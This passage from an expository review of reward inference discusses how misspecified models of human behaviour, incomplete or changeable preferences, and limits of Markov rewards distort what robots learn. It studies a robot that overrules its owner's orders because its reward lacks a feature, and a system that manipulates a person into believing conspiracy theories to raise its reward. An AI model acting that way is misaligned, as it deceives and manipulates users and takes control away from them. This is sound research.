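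The reason is easiest to see in a single repeated choice. A perfectly rational person who likes coffee more than tea always takes coffee, whether the difference is slight or enormous. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time if the difference is 1 and 95 per cent if it is 3, so an observer who knows β can work out the size of the preference. Chan and colleagues prove that the gap can be as wide as possible. For some families of problems,

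I(θ; rational behaviour) = 0 and I(θ; noisily rational behaviour) = log |Θ|,

where I is the information that a person's complete policy carries about their reward θ, and |Θ| is the number of possible rewards. The rational person reveals nothing and the noisy one reveals everything.

All this depends on the robot knowing which bias the person has. When the robot assumed noisy rationality for people with other biases, its estimates often ended up further from the truth than its initial guesses. In one grid, a short-sighted walker headed for a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. The robot inferred that the distant reward couldn't be much larger. Assuming the wrong model harmed the robot's learning far more than the biases themselves did when the robot modeled them correctly.

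Some of that harm may come from overconfidence, because the robot assumed β = 10 throughout. Encouragingly, an approximate model was often enough. A robot that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a robot that modeled short-sightedness as steep discounting when the person actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

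### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

Simulations can't establish how accurate a human model has to be, because they cover only the errors someone thought to simulate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a general answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and proved two theorems that seem to support opposite conclusions.

Let π\*(a | s; θ) be the probability that a real person with reward parameters θ takes action a in state s, and let π̃(a | s; θ) be the probability in the robot's model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π\* ‖ π̃), measures how badly the model predicts the person, and is zero when the two distributions are identical. The person's true parameters are θ\*, and the robot infers the parameters θ̂ that make the observed actions most likely under its model.

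The discouraging theorem concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any model π̃, any finite set of observations and any ε > 0, however small, there is a possible person π\* for whom

KL(π\* ‖ π̃) < ε in every state and for every reward, but ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² > ½ × max ‖θ − θ′‖².

The maximum is over all pairs of possible parameters. The inferred reward can be about as wrong as possible even when the model of people is almost perfect.

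In an example like the paper's, a lamp has a dimmer that runs from 0 to 1, and people differ in how bright they like it. One person likes dim light, but within a tiny sliver at the top of the dial, they are a billion times more likely to choose a setting than noisy rationality predicts. If the sliver is a trillionth of the dial's width, they still choose a setting there less than once in a thousand times, so the model predicts their choices very well. But if the robot's only observation is one of those times, it will conclude that they love bright light.

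People presumably don't have quirks that match whatever a robot happens to have observed, and Hong and colleagues say such a case is unlikely in practice. But under the theorem, an accurate human model alone can't guarantee an accurate learned reward.

Their encouraging theorem adds a condition, strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of the probability of an action against the reward parameters, and the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c > 0. If this holds for both the person and the model, then

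E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)],

where the average on the left is over sets of observations, and the one on the right is over the states the person visits, with the true reward. The squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Because the error is squared, halving this limit on the distance between θ̂ and θ\* means reducing the divergence to a quarter.

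To see how tight the limit is, suppose a person's true preference for coffee over tea is 1, but they always behave as if it were 0.39 stronger. With both drinks within reach, they take coffee 80 per cent of the time, whereas their true utilities and β = 1 would predict 73 per cent. The divergence is about 0.013. For a choice between two drinks, the bend in the curve is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking coffee. If the robot considers preferences of up to 3 in either direction, c is about 0.03. The theorem then limits the robot's error to about 0.9, while its actual error is 0.39. The guarantee gets weaker as people become more consistent, because p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero.

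For particular biases the limits are much looser. If a person misjudges what their actions lead to, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

times the size of the misjudgement. In their grid worlds, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor γ of 0.98, that is 100,000 times the misjudgement. The formula says that the damage shrinks as the person's beliefs improve, but it hardly limits how large the damage can be.

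Real people probably don't meet the condition. It roughly requires that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that even an unbiased walker can violate this. In their example, on a three-by-three grid, going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

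In her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) said that log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". She called noisy rationality "completely wrong" but said it can be useful. She concluded that better human models would probably lead to better inferred rewards, and that without them we might get catastrophically bad ones.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the robot inferred the reward more accurately when its model of people was more accurate. In grid worlds and the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, the inferred reward got gradually worse as the researchers made a simulated person more biased. They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a network to imitate the whole group. The robot had to infer where the landing pad was, using a model of the pilot that combined this network with a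 near-perfect pilot. The more weight the researchers gave the network, the better the robot located the pad.

This test is fairly easy, because every step moved the model directly towards the truth. A researcher might correct a model to account for people's short-sightedness but not for their false beliefs about gravity. If the two errors had been partly cancelling each other, correcting only one could make the learned reward less accurate.

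### What each human model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines whether a robot with unlimited observations would learn a reward that gets the best policies right or, more demandingly, one that ranks all policies correctly. The paper objects to measuring the error by the distance between parameters. A reward that favours coffee over tea by 0.01 is very close to one that favours tea by 0.01, but the robot should serve a different drink under each. It should serve coffee whether the reward favours coffee by 1 or by 100, even though those two values are far apart.

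| Robot's human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | None | None |
| The person is noisily rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | A wrong β |
| The person maximises reward plus randomness (maximum causal entropy) | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

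In symbols, a robot that assumes noisy rationality finds the right best policies if and only if the person's policy π gives every action some probability and satisfies

argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q\*(s, a) in every state s,

where argmax picks out the action or actions with the highest value, and Q\*(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a and acting perfectly afterwards. The exact probabilities don't matter. To get the whole ranking right, the robot needs π(a | s) to be proportional to exp(β × Q\*(s, a)) for some positive β, though not necessarily the β it assumed.

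The condition for the best policies is fairly weak and probably holds for most everyday choices. It fails when a bias makes people usually choose the worse option, as with the coffee lover who takes the nearest drink every morning. The condition for the whole ranking holds only if people's errors follow the exponential formula exactly, and no one's errors do.

A wrong β is the only harmless error in the table, but Ghosal and colleagues found it very harmful. The results differ because the robots have different amounts of data and consider different sets of rewards. With unlimited observations, a robot learns that a coffee lover fetches the distant coffee 73 per cent of the time. If it assumes β = 10, it infers that coffee is better by 0.1 rather than 1, but it shrinks every other preference tenfold too, so the ranking stays the same. A robot that has seen one choice and is considering two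 fixed hypotheses can't rescale its estimates this way, so it becomes overconfident.

None of the three models tolerates a mistake about how the person discounts the future or about what the person's actions lead to. One might hope that a slight mistake would at least do only slight harm. In their 2024 work, Skalse and Abate prove that it need not. They use a distance d between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they are opposites. If the person's discount factor is γ₂ and the robot assumes γ₁, then for any γ₁ ≠ γ₂ and any ε < 0.5,

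no guarantee that d(inferred reward, true reward) ≤ ε can hold for every true reward,

except in trivial environments where actions make no difference to what happens next. This applies even if the two discount factors differ by a millionth.

This can happen when large rewards nearly cancel. For example, using a cupboard might subtract 9,000 points and add 10,000 one step later. Someone with a discount factor of 0.90 doesn't care whether they use it, since 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the later gain at 9,100. To explain the person's indifference, it has to get the loss or the gain wrong by about 100 points, which is far larger than any preference between tea and coffee.

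Few people have preferences involving anything like that cupboard. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, and acknowledge that some of their negative results can disappear if the set of reward functions is restricted. They also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can conceal a complete reversal of the reward, but note that the proof relies on people who hardly care either way. With β = 1, someone who takes coffee 50.25 per cent of the time and someone who takes it 49.75 per cent of the time have opposite preferences, but neither will mind much which drink the robot brings.

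Still, a robot working with real people does not meet the requirement to get their discounting and beliefs exactly right. The pilots in Reddy and colleagues' study misunderstood the physics, and a person who discounts hyperbolically has no single γ for the robot to match. In practice, a robot's main protection is that its reward has only a few plausible features, as in the Lunar Lander test, where only the pad's position was unknown.

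### Features the robot doesn't have

A short list of features may leave out something the person cares about. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this risk in *Should Robots be Obedient?* with a game played over many rounds. In each round, the person orders the robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the robot share a reward, but only the person knows its feature weights. Because the person sometimes gives a poor order, the robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that seems best under that estimate.

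If the robot's model is correct, this beats obedience. Milli and colleagues prove that for the best such robot,

E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)] ≥ 0 in every round,

and that the robot gains nothing only if it always obeys, which is the best policy only when the person never errs. In the long run, the more often people make mistakes, the more they gain from a robot that sometimes overrules them.

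A robot's reward function can also lack a feature that matters to its owner. Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen by routes that take 5, 10 or 15 seconds, and its reward function includes only travel time. Its owner orders it to take the 10-second route because a cat is asleep on each of the others. If the robot infers that the owner likes short trips, it takes the 5-second route, and if it infers that they like long ones, it takes the 15-second route. Whatever weight the robot gives to travel time, the 10-second route never scores higher than both of the others, so the robot will disobey however often the owner repeats the order.

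Milli and colleagues found in simulations that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should, and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more, and still did better than robots that simply followed orders. This suggests giving a robot more features than it seems to need. But that conflicts with the lesson of the cupboard example, because more features leave more room for strange rewards.

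They also found a way for a robot to detect the problem. A robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood should almost always obey the first order, because some set of weights nearly always makes that order the best action. If its estimate favors refusing the first order, the robot is probably missing a feature and should default to obedience. The robot in the hall would detect the problem this way only if its designers had programmed it to treat the order for the middle route as a sign that it was missing a feature.

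Omitting features from a reward is more dangerous when the robot optimises that reward strongly. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that leaves out some of what a person cares about can make the outcome arbitrarily bad for that person.

### Options the person didn't have

Jeon and colleagues warned that a robot has to guess which options a person was choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) examined what happens when the robot guesses wrong. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one in the flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

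Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava, and varied which options the robot believed the people had. When the robot was wrong about those options, it usually learned a somewhat different reward but chose an equally good route. The worst results came when the robot thought the person had options they lacked, including the best one, and also overlooked options they had.

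An example shows why the combination is so bad. Someone with a sore shoulder can reach only the bottom shelf, which holds a chipped mug and a plastic beaker, and takes the mug. The robot assumes they could also have reached the good mugs on the top shelf, and it hasn't noticed the beaker. The chipped mug is the worst of the items it considers, but because the person seems to have chosen it over every good mug, the robot concludes that they like chipped mugs best. If it had noticed the beaker, it would at least have learned that they prefer the chipped mug to the beaker.

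Realistic misunderstandings can have the same effect. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at a square called the goal, as people tend to when they hear that word. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed the person could also have stopped elsewhere. Every route to the goal crossed lava, so when the person chose the best route they had considered, the robot inferred a badly wrong reward.

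Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mistakes cancel out on average. Write C_H for the person's real options and C_R for the options the robot assumes. If the person would make the same choice from either set, and the two sets are as likely to occur one way round as the other, then

E[regret(C_H, C_R)] = 0,

where regret is how much worse the robot does than it would have done with the right set. For every case in which the mistake hurts, the reverse mistake helps by the same amount. Designers' mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced. A designer can easily list everything in a shop or a kitchen, but can't easily tell what a shopper noticed, so robots will presumably credit people with too many options more often than too few.

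*I Know What You Meant* (2020), by Jonnavittula and Losey, takes the cautious approach of starting with too few options. The robot begins with only the demonstrations the person gave, then adds variations the same person could surely have produced, such as motions that need slightly different or simpler joystick movements. This would protect the person with the sore shoulder, since the robot would never assume they could reach the top shelf. But in Freedman and colleagues' tests, robots that left out some of the person's real options tended to become overconfident.

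### Measuring the error in real people

Researchers can't directly compare an inferred reward with what a real person wants. Chan and colleagues point out that asking people wouldn't fully solve this, because the same biases could distort their answers.

Studies with human participants usually avoid this problem by assigning the goal, as Ghosal and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and the 2025 AssistanceZero study did. Such studies can show how people's clumsiness or false beliefs mislead a robot, but they leave out errors that arise when two of a person's own goals conflict.

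A robot could sometimes run a better test itself by changing the situation to separate the explanations. If it put the coffee beside the tea for a few mornings, someone who takes whatever is nearest might choose coffee, while someone who prefers tea would keep choosing tea. The test would not distinguish a preference for tea from a habit of taking tea wherever it is.

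## Do people have a single utility to be found?

A robot can be wrong about whether someone prefers tea to coffee only if that person has a preference. In most experiments, researchers ensure this by choosing the goal themselves. Some critics argue that outside these experiments, people often have no single utility function for a robot to find. If so, better models of human error can't fully solve the problem.

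### Options a person leaves unranked

Suppose a patient going home after a stroke has to choose how her care robot will behave. Under the independence plan, it stays in the next room unless she calls. Under the safety plan, it walks beside her and holds her arm. After days of thought, she prefers neither plan to the other. The supplier then takes $10 a month off the independence plan. She would rather have that plan with the discount than without it, but the discount doesn't settle her choice between the two plans.

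If she had thought the two plans equally good, any improvement to one would have made her prefer it. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked, so no utility function can represent them. Let I be the independence plan, I⁺ the same plan with the discount, and S the safety plan. Suppose a utility function u gives one option a higher number than another exactly when she prefers it.

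1. She prefers neither I nor S, so u(I) = u(S).
2. She prefers neither I⁺ nor S, so u(I⁺) = u(S).
3. It follows that u(I⁺) = u(I), but she prefers I⁺ to I, so u(I⁺) > u(I), a contradiction.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that a person can compare any two gambles, so it doesn't cover someone who can't. The philosophers Ruth Chang and Elizabeth Anderson argue that some values have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on their work and give the example of a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that describing all goals by rewards rules out goals that involve values with no common scale.

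Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete. Ordinary choices can't easily show this, because someone who has to pick will pick something.

A defender of utility functions can use that last point to argue that a gap in the patient's preferences hardly matters for prediction. Suppose she is noisily rational with β = 1, the two plans are worth the same to her, and the discount is worth 0.05. She will then choose the independence plan 51 per cent of the time with the discount and 50 per cent without it. A robot could hardly distinguish these choices from those of a patient with a gap in her preferences.

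The difference between a tie and no ranking matters more when the robot acts for her. If her preferences are tied, anything can break the tie, and the robot could reasonably choose the independence plan because it uses less electricity. If she hasn't ranked the plans, the lower electricity use doesn't settle the choice, just as the discount didn't, and the robot should ask her.

Another defence is that a rational person would fill in the gaps in her preferences, because otherwise others could exploit her. Suppose the patient has the discounted independence plan. She doesn't prefer it to the safety plan, so she agrees to swap. She doesn't prefer the safety plan to the full-price independence plan, so she agrees to swap again, and now pays $10 a month more for the plan she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following work by Thornley and Petersen, reply that she can avoid this loss by never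 accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the discounted plan, she would refuse the full-price one. I think this reply works, but it makes her choice depend on what she gave up earlier as well as on what is on offer now.

### Preferences that depend on the question

The way options are presented also changes how people rank them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which two groups of students decided whether to leave with a coffee mug or with money. Students who chose between receiving the mug and receiving money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who first received the mug and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12.

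Loss aversion explains the difference, since the sellers were thinking about losing a mug and the choosers about gaining one. It doesn't show whether the sellers' $7.12 is too high or the choosers' $3.12 is too low. In another study, workers chose a free snack that would arrive a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack in the late afternoon than after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. A robot that does someone's weekly shopping would infer different tastes from choices the person made at two o'clock and at five.

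People sometimes seem to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a circle that no utility function can fit. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series that ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Some people tended to choose the larger prize when the two gambles were neighbours in the series, because the odds looked much the same, but chose the better odds when the gambles came from opposite ends. Later reanalyses found fewer genuine circles than Tversky had reported. People answer such questions inconsistently, and that alone can produce circles. Someone who chose between each pair of three options by tossing a coin would produce a circle one time in four. Circular preferences are therefore weaker evidence against a single utility than the mug results are.

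With the repairs to human models described earlier, we would treat the gap between $3.12 and $7.12 as the effect of a bias and try to infer the true value. Many behavioural economists do the same when they advise governments, an approach called preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that it assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the person does. Economists describe the shell's psychology in detail but take the inner agent's rationality for granted.

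Infante and colleagues test the idea by imagining Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this doesn't settle how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasoning leaves the two unranked, he may still feel drawn to the item at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Removing Joe's errors may therefore reveal no preference between cake and fruit.

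The objection applies directly to prospect theory, which Kwon and colleagues used to predict how people stack cups with a robot. Consider a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised, in which people make two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- An 11 per cent chance of $500,000, or a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000.

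Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Let a be the utility of $500,000 and b the utility of $2,500,000, with nothing worth 0. The first choice implies a > 0.1b + 0.89a, which simplifies to 0.11a > 0.1b. The second implies 0.1b > 0.11a, so no utility function satisfies both.

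The statistician Leonard Savage, who believed that rational people maximise expected utility, found that he had these preferences himself. He imagined each choice as a draw from 100 lottery tickets. On 89 of the tickets, it makes no difference which option he picks, and on the other 11, the two choices offer the same options. He decided that he had been wrong to choose the chance of $2,500,000. Infante and colleagues don't object to Savage's change of mind, but they see no reason why his reasoning should be the only correct one. Someone else might still prefer the chance of the larger prize and give up the certain $500,000 instead.

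Prospect theory fits the original pattern by giving more than 1 per cent weight to a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing. A robot could treat the extra weight as an error and remove it, as some economists have proposed that professionals do when they make decisions for a client. Infante and colleagues ask what the error is, since the person has just heard that the chance is 1 per cent and would give that figure if asked.

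They accept that some mistakes are clear. Households often fail to choose the cheapest supplier of the same gas or electricity, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. The pilots who misjudged a spacecraft's inertia also made a clear mistake, because we can use physics to show what they got wrong. We have no similar fact to show how much someone should mind losing a mug. So I would sooner trust a robot to correct false beliefs than to correct loss aversion.

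*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences don't have to belong to an agent hidden inside the person, which answers the charge of bad psychology. But a student's attitudes could fit together whether they valued the mug at $3, $7 or anything in between, so a robot would still need a reason to pick one value.

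### A car that drives as its owner does

Roboticists have often assumed that a self-driving car should learn its owner's driving style. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether owners would like this. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles so that nobody would recognise their own driving.

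Overall, people preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). But on each task, between 80 and 93 per cent of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and they were often wrong about which one that was. The style they believed to be theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style. One participant complained that a car left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably", although it was driving exactly as that participant had.

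A car that inferred a reward from these people's driving might predict their driving well and still give them a ride they didn't want. Asking them how they want it to drive might not help either, because those who asked it to drive as they do would often get a style they liked less.

However, the study doesn't show that these people lacked a single utility. Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control, so a reward function with a feature for who is driving could fit both sessions. Preferences also varied with the task. When a slow car ahead forced a lane change, several people had left more room in their own driving than even the defensive car did, and on average people preferred a more aggressive style than their own. A defender of a single utility could add a feature for this too, but would then have to show that it predicts something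 new.

The evidence is also fairly thin. Most participants were between 18 and 24, the simulator didn't move, and people could only choose their favorite of four styles. The significance test seems to have treated each person's preference on each task as a separate data point, which makes the sample look larger than 15 people.

### Wants that the robot changes

Suppose the stroke patient tries the safety plan. After six months of the robot holding her arm, she has lost the confidence to walk alone and no longer wants to. A robot that learns from her latest choices will infer that the safety plan was right for her. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can't represent this change in what she wants, because it assumes that her reward parameters θ are fixed.

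*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which θ can change. In this model, θ stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects their evaluations. Each action of the AI system can change θ as well as the state of the world, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. If no policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have, the mathematics alone doesn't determine what the system should do.

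In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores being shown them at −100 before he believes any and at +100 once he does. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0, and the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in simple cases of this kind, if a person would give higher scores on average after being changed, a system that plans far enough ahead always earns a higher total by changing them.

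They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's reward functions an AI system should serve, and find a flaw in each.

| Reward function the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The one the person has at each moment | The system makes the person easier to please |
| The one they have at the end | Nothing counts against manipulating them along the way |
| The one they had at the start | The person can't change their mind |
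| Those they would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
| The one they have at each moment, if the system leaves its development unchanged | Often the system can only do nothing |
| The one they have now, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable and may still use tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| One that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
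| All of them, by never doing worse than inaction on any | Often the system can only do nothing |

Serving the reward function a person had at the start can go badly wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

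Carroll and colleagues cite Evans and colleagues' program as one example of picking a single reward function as correct. The program gave Alice's plan to eat at the vegetarian cafe priority over the donuts.

A defender of reward functions can restore a single function by including the person's state of mind in the state of the world. The function then gives −100 for showing conspiracy theories to an unconvinced Bob and +100 for showing them to a convinced one. But a system that maximises this function still converts Bob, because it serves what he wants at each moment. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that including the person's state of mind doesn't settle whose evaluation should count.

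They also note that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence seems desirable. Suppose a robot persuades the stroke patient to do exercises she hates, and a month later she loves them. If the scores are the same as Bob's, the robot's policy rates just as well as in his case, but most people would think much better of it. The difference presumably lies in how the robot changed her mind and whether it gave her good reasons, and the scores don't include that information.

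These cases are all invented and don't show how much real robots change what people want. A robot arm that hands someone a mug probably changes very little in ten seconds, while a companion robot that lives with someone for years might change a great deal. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when preferences change.

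### Goals that rewards can't add up to

A person may have a stable goal that the usual kind of reward function, a Markov reward, cannot express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no such reward can express certain tasks. One of their examples is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

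A smaller case shows why. Suppose someone passes a robot at two doorways on every trip and wants to be predictable, so they want to pass on the left both times or on the right both times. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for passing on the left and right at the first doorway, and l₂ and r₂ the rewards at the second. Both consistent trips should score higher than both mixed ones. But

(l₁ + l₂) + (r₁ + r₂) = (l₁ + r₂) + (r₁ + l₂).

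Whatever the rewards are, the two consistent trips have the same combined score as the two mixed trips, so the consistent trips can't both score higher than both mixed ones.

Such tasks are not rare, at least among tasks picked at random. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting they tried produced some sets that no Markov reward could express. They also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward when one exists.

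Another of their theorems shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. This complicates the earlier defence that reward models gain content when one reward has to explain a person's behaviour in several kitchens. If no single reward explains it, the person may still have had one goal throughout, of a kind that Markov rewards can't express.

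The standard remedy is to add information to the state. If the state at the second doorway includes the side the person chose at the first, a reward for choosing the same side again solves the problem. Promises have to be recorded in the same way, and tracking whether each of 20 promises is outstanding multiplies the number of states by 2²⁰, or about a million. The designer also has to foresee what will need recording.

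Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. The preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and one more. Let t be a single step and h everything that happens after it. The five conditions hold if and only if there is a utility function of the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

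where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, sets how much the rest counts after that step. The added condition is that if one future is better than another by some amount, then putting the same step t before both must leave it better by γ(t) times that amount. So an earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse it. The person at the doorways breaks this condition. After passing on the left, they prefer to pass on the left again, and after passing on the right, they prefer the right.

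Bowling and colleagues respond to the evidence that people are irrational by separating people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. That is fair, but their theorem then applies only to people whose goals meet the five conditions. The stroke patient's goals fail the first condition. Bowling and colleagues themselves distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana from having no preference at all.

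They also show that goals with a limit can break the conditions. Suppose the patient wants as much time alone as possible, provided that her chance of a fall this month is no more than 1 per cent. One schedule gives her 5 hours a day alone with a 0.5 per cent chance of a fall, and another gives her 10 hours with a 2 per cent chance. She picks the 5-hour schedule, because the other exceeds her limit. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that she will spend the month in hospital, with no time alone and no risk of falling. This halves her average time alone and her chance of a fall under each schedule. The 10-hour schedule now carries a 1 per cent chance of a fall, which is within her limit, so she switches to it. The switch violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's fourth condition.

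I agree with the theorem here. A possible stay in hospital is a poor reason to take more risks at home, and the patient presumably meant her limit to apply to her time at home. But people often state goals as limits, and a robot that took hers literally would misunderstand what she wanted.

### One number or several

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that maximising a single reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities, and that one reward can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that an intelligent agent needs a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective.

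Their best argument is that no set of weights can explain some reasonable choices. Suppose three care plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for independence and safety. If independence has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the plans total 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced plan. But many patients would choose it, since each of the others scores zero on something they value. Robotics models that represent a person's preferences as a weighted sum of features have this limitation if the features measure how much of each thing the person gets.

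A single number can still describe these patients' preferences. If a plan's utility is the lower of its two scores, the three plans get 0, 0 and 4, and the balanced plan scores highest. So the example counts against weighted sums but not against utility functions in general. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with people who put one value strictly first, such as those for whom no amount of comfort makes up for any loss of safety. If safety and comfort can both vary continuously, no single-number utility can represent those preferences.

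They also argue that animals have several objectives. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours, so they say the body couldn't combine the two into one signal. This is less convincing, because a single reward can depend on both how hungry the animal is and how badly it is hurt. Their point about changing goals seems more useful for robots. If a robot has kept separate scores for independence and safety, it can adapt at once when the patient decides that safety matters more, whereas a robot that has learned only the total has to start learning again.

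The dispute is mainly about how to build intelligent machines, and a robot's model of people can work even if neither side is right about them. A later theoretical paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), derives conditions under which a single reward can express tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. The patient may have a modal goal, such as being able to leave the house even on days when she stays in.

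### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a human decision in three stages. First, the person evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to them. Then they commensurate the values, weighing them against each other as far as they can in the situation, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they decide using whatever ranking they have. The stroke patient can easily evaluate both plans, but she gets stuck at the second stage. A robot with this model could represent her difficulty in weighing the values instead of recording a tie.

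Vector rewards are one way to build such a model. They could score each plan for independence, safety and monthly savings, giving the independence plan (8, 2, 0), its discounted version (8, 2, 10) and the safety plan (2, 8, 0). One plan ranks above another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The discounted plan then ranks above the full-price one, but neither ranks above or below the safety plan, a pattern that no single utility function could represent.

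Few options in real life beat others on every score, so a robot that stopped to ask whenever two values conflicted would even ask which mug to use if one was prettier and the other was closer. The second stage is supposed to prevent this, since people can easily weigh most everyday values against each other. But the robot then has to learn when people can do this, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that people's decisions alone may not reveal enough. They suggest using language models as a source of knowledge about what words like "helpful" mean.

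For promises and other goals that extend over time, they recommend temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. The formula

G(promised → F done)

says that at every moment (G), if the person has made a promise, then at some later moment (F) they carry it out. The formula describes the whole pattern directly, so nobody has to work out what each step towards keeping the promise is worth. Another option is a reward machine, which keeps a short record of progress through a task and gives rewards that depend on it. At the two doorways, it would need to remember only "left" or "right".

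These alternatives can express more than a Markov reward, but no experiments have yet shown that the three-stage model predicts people better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also admit that every way of representing preferences has to trade off how much it can express against how easily a computer can learn and use it. Reward functions are popular partly because they are short. A complete list of someone's comparisons between possible futures could express almost anything, but it would be enormous and would give a robot little guidance in a new situation.

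### A reward for one task

The best defence of reward functions in robotics is that a robot seldom needs a person's whole utility function. A robot arm that hands someone a mug needs to know how that person weighs a comfortable grip against a quick handover. Most people can weigh those two things, their preferences probably won't change during the handover, and their earlier promises don't affect the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely agree, accepting that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a particular context, so a local utility function can represent their preferences there.

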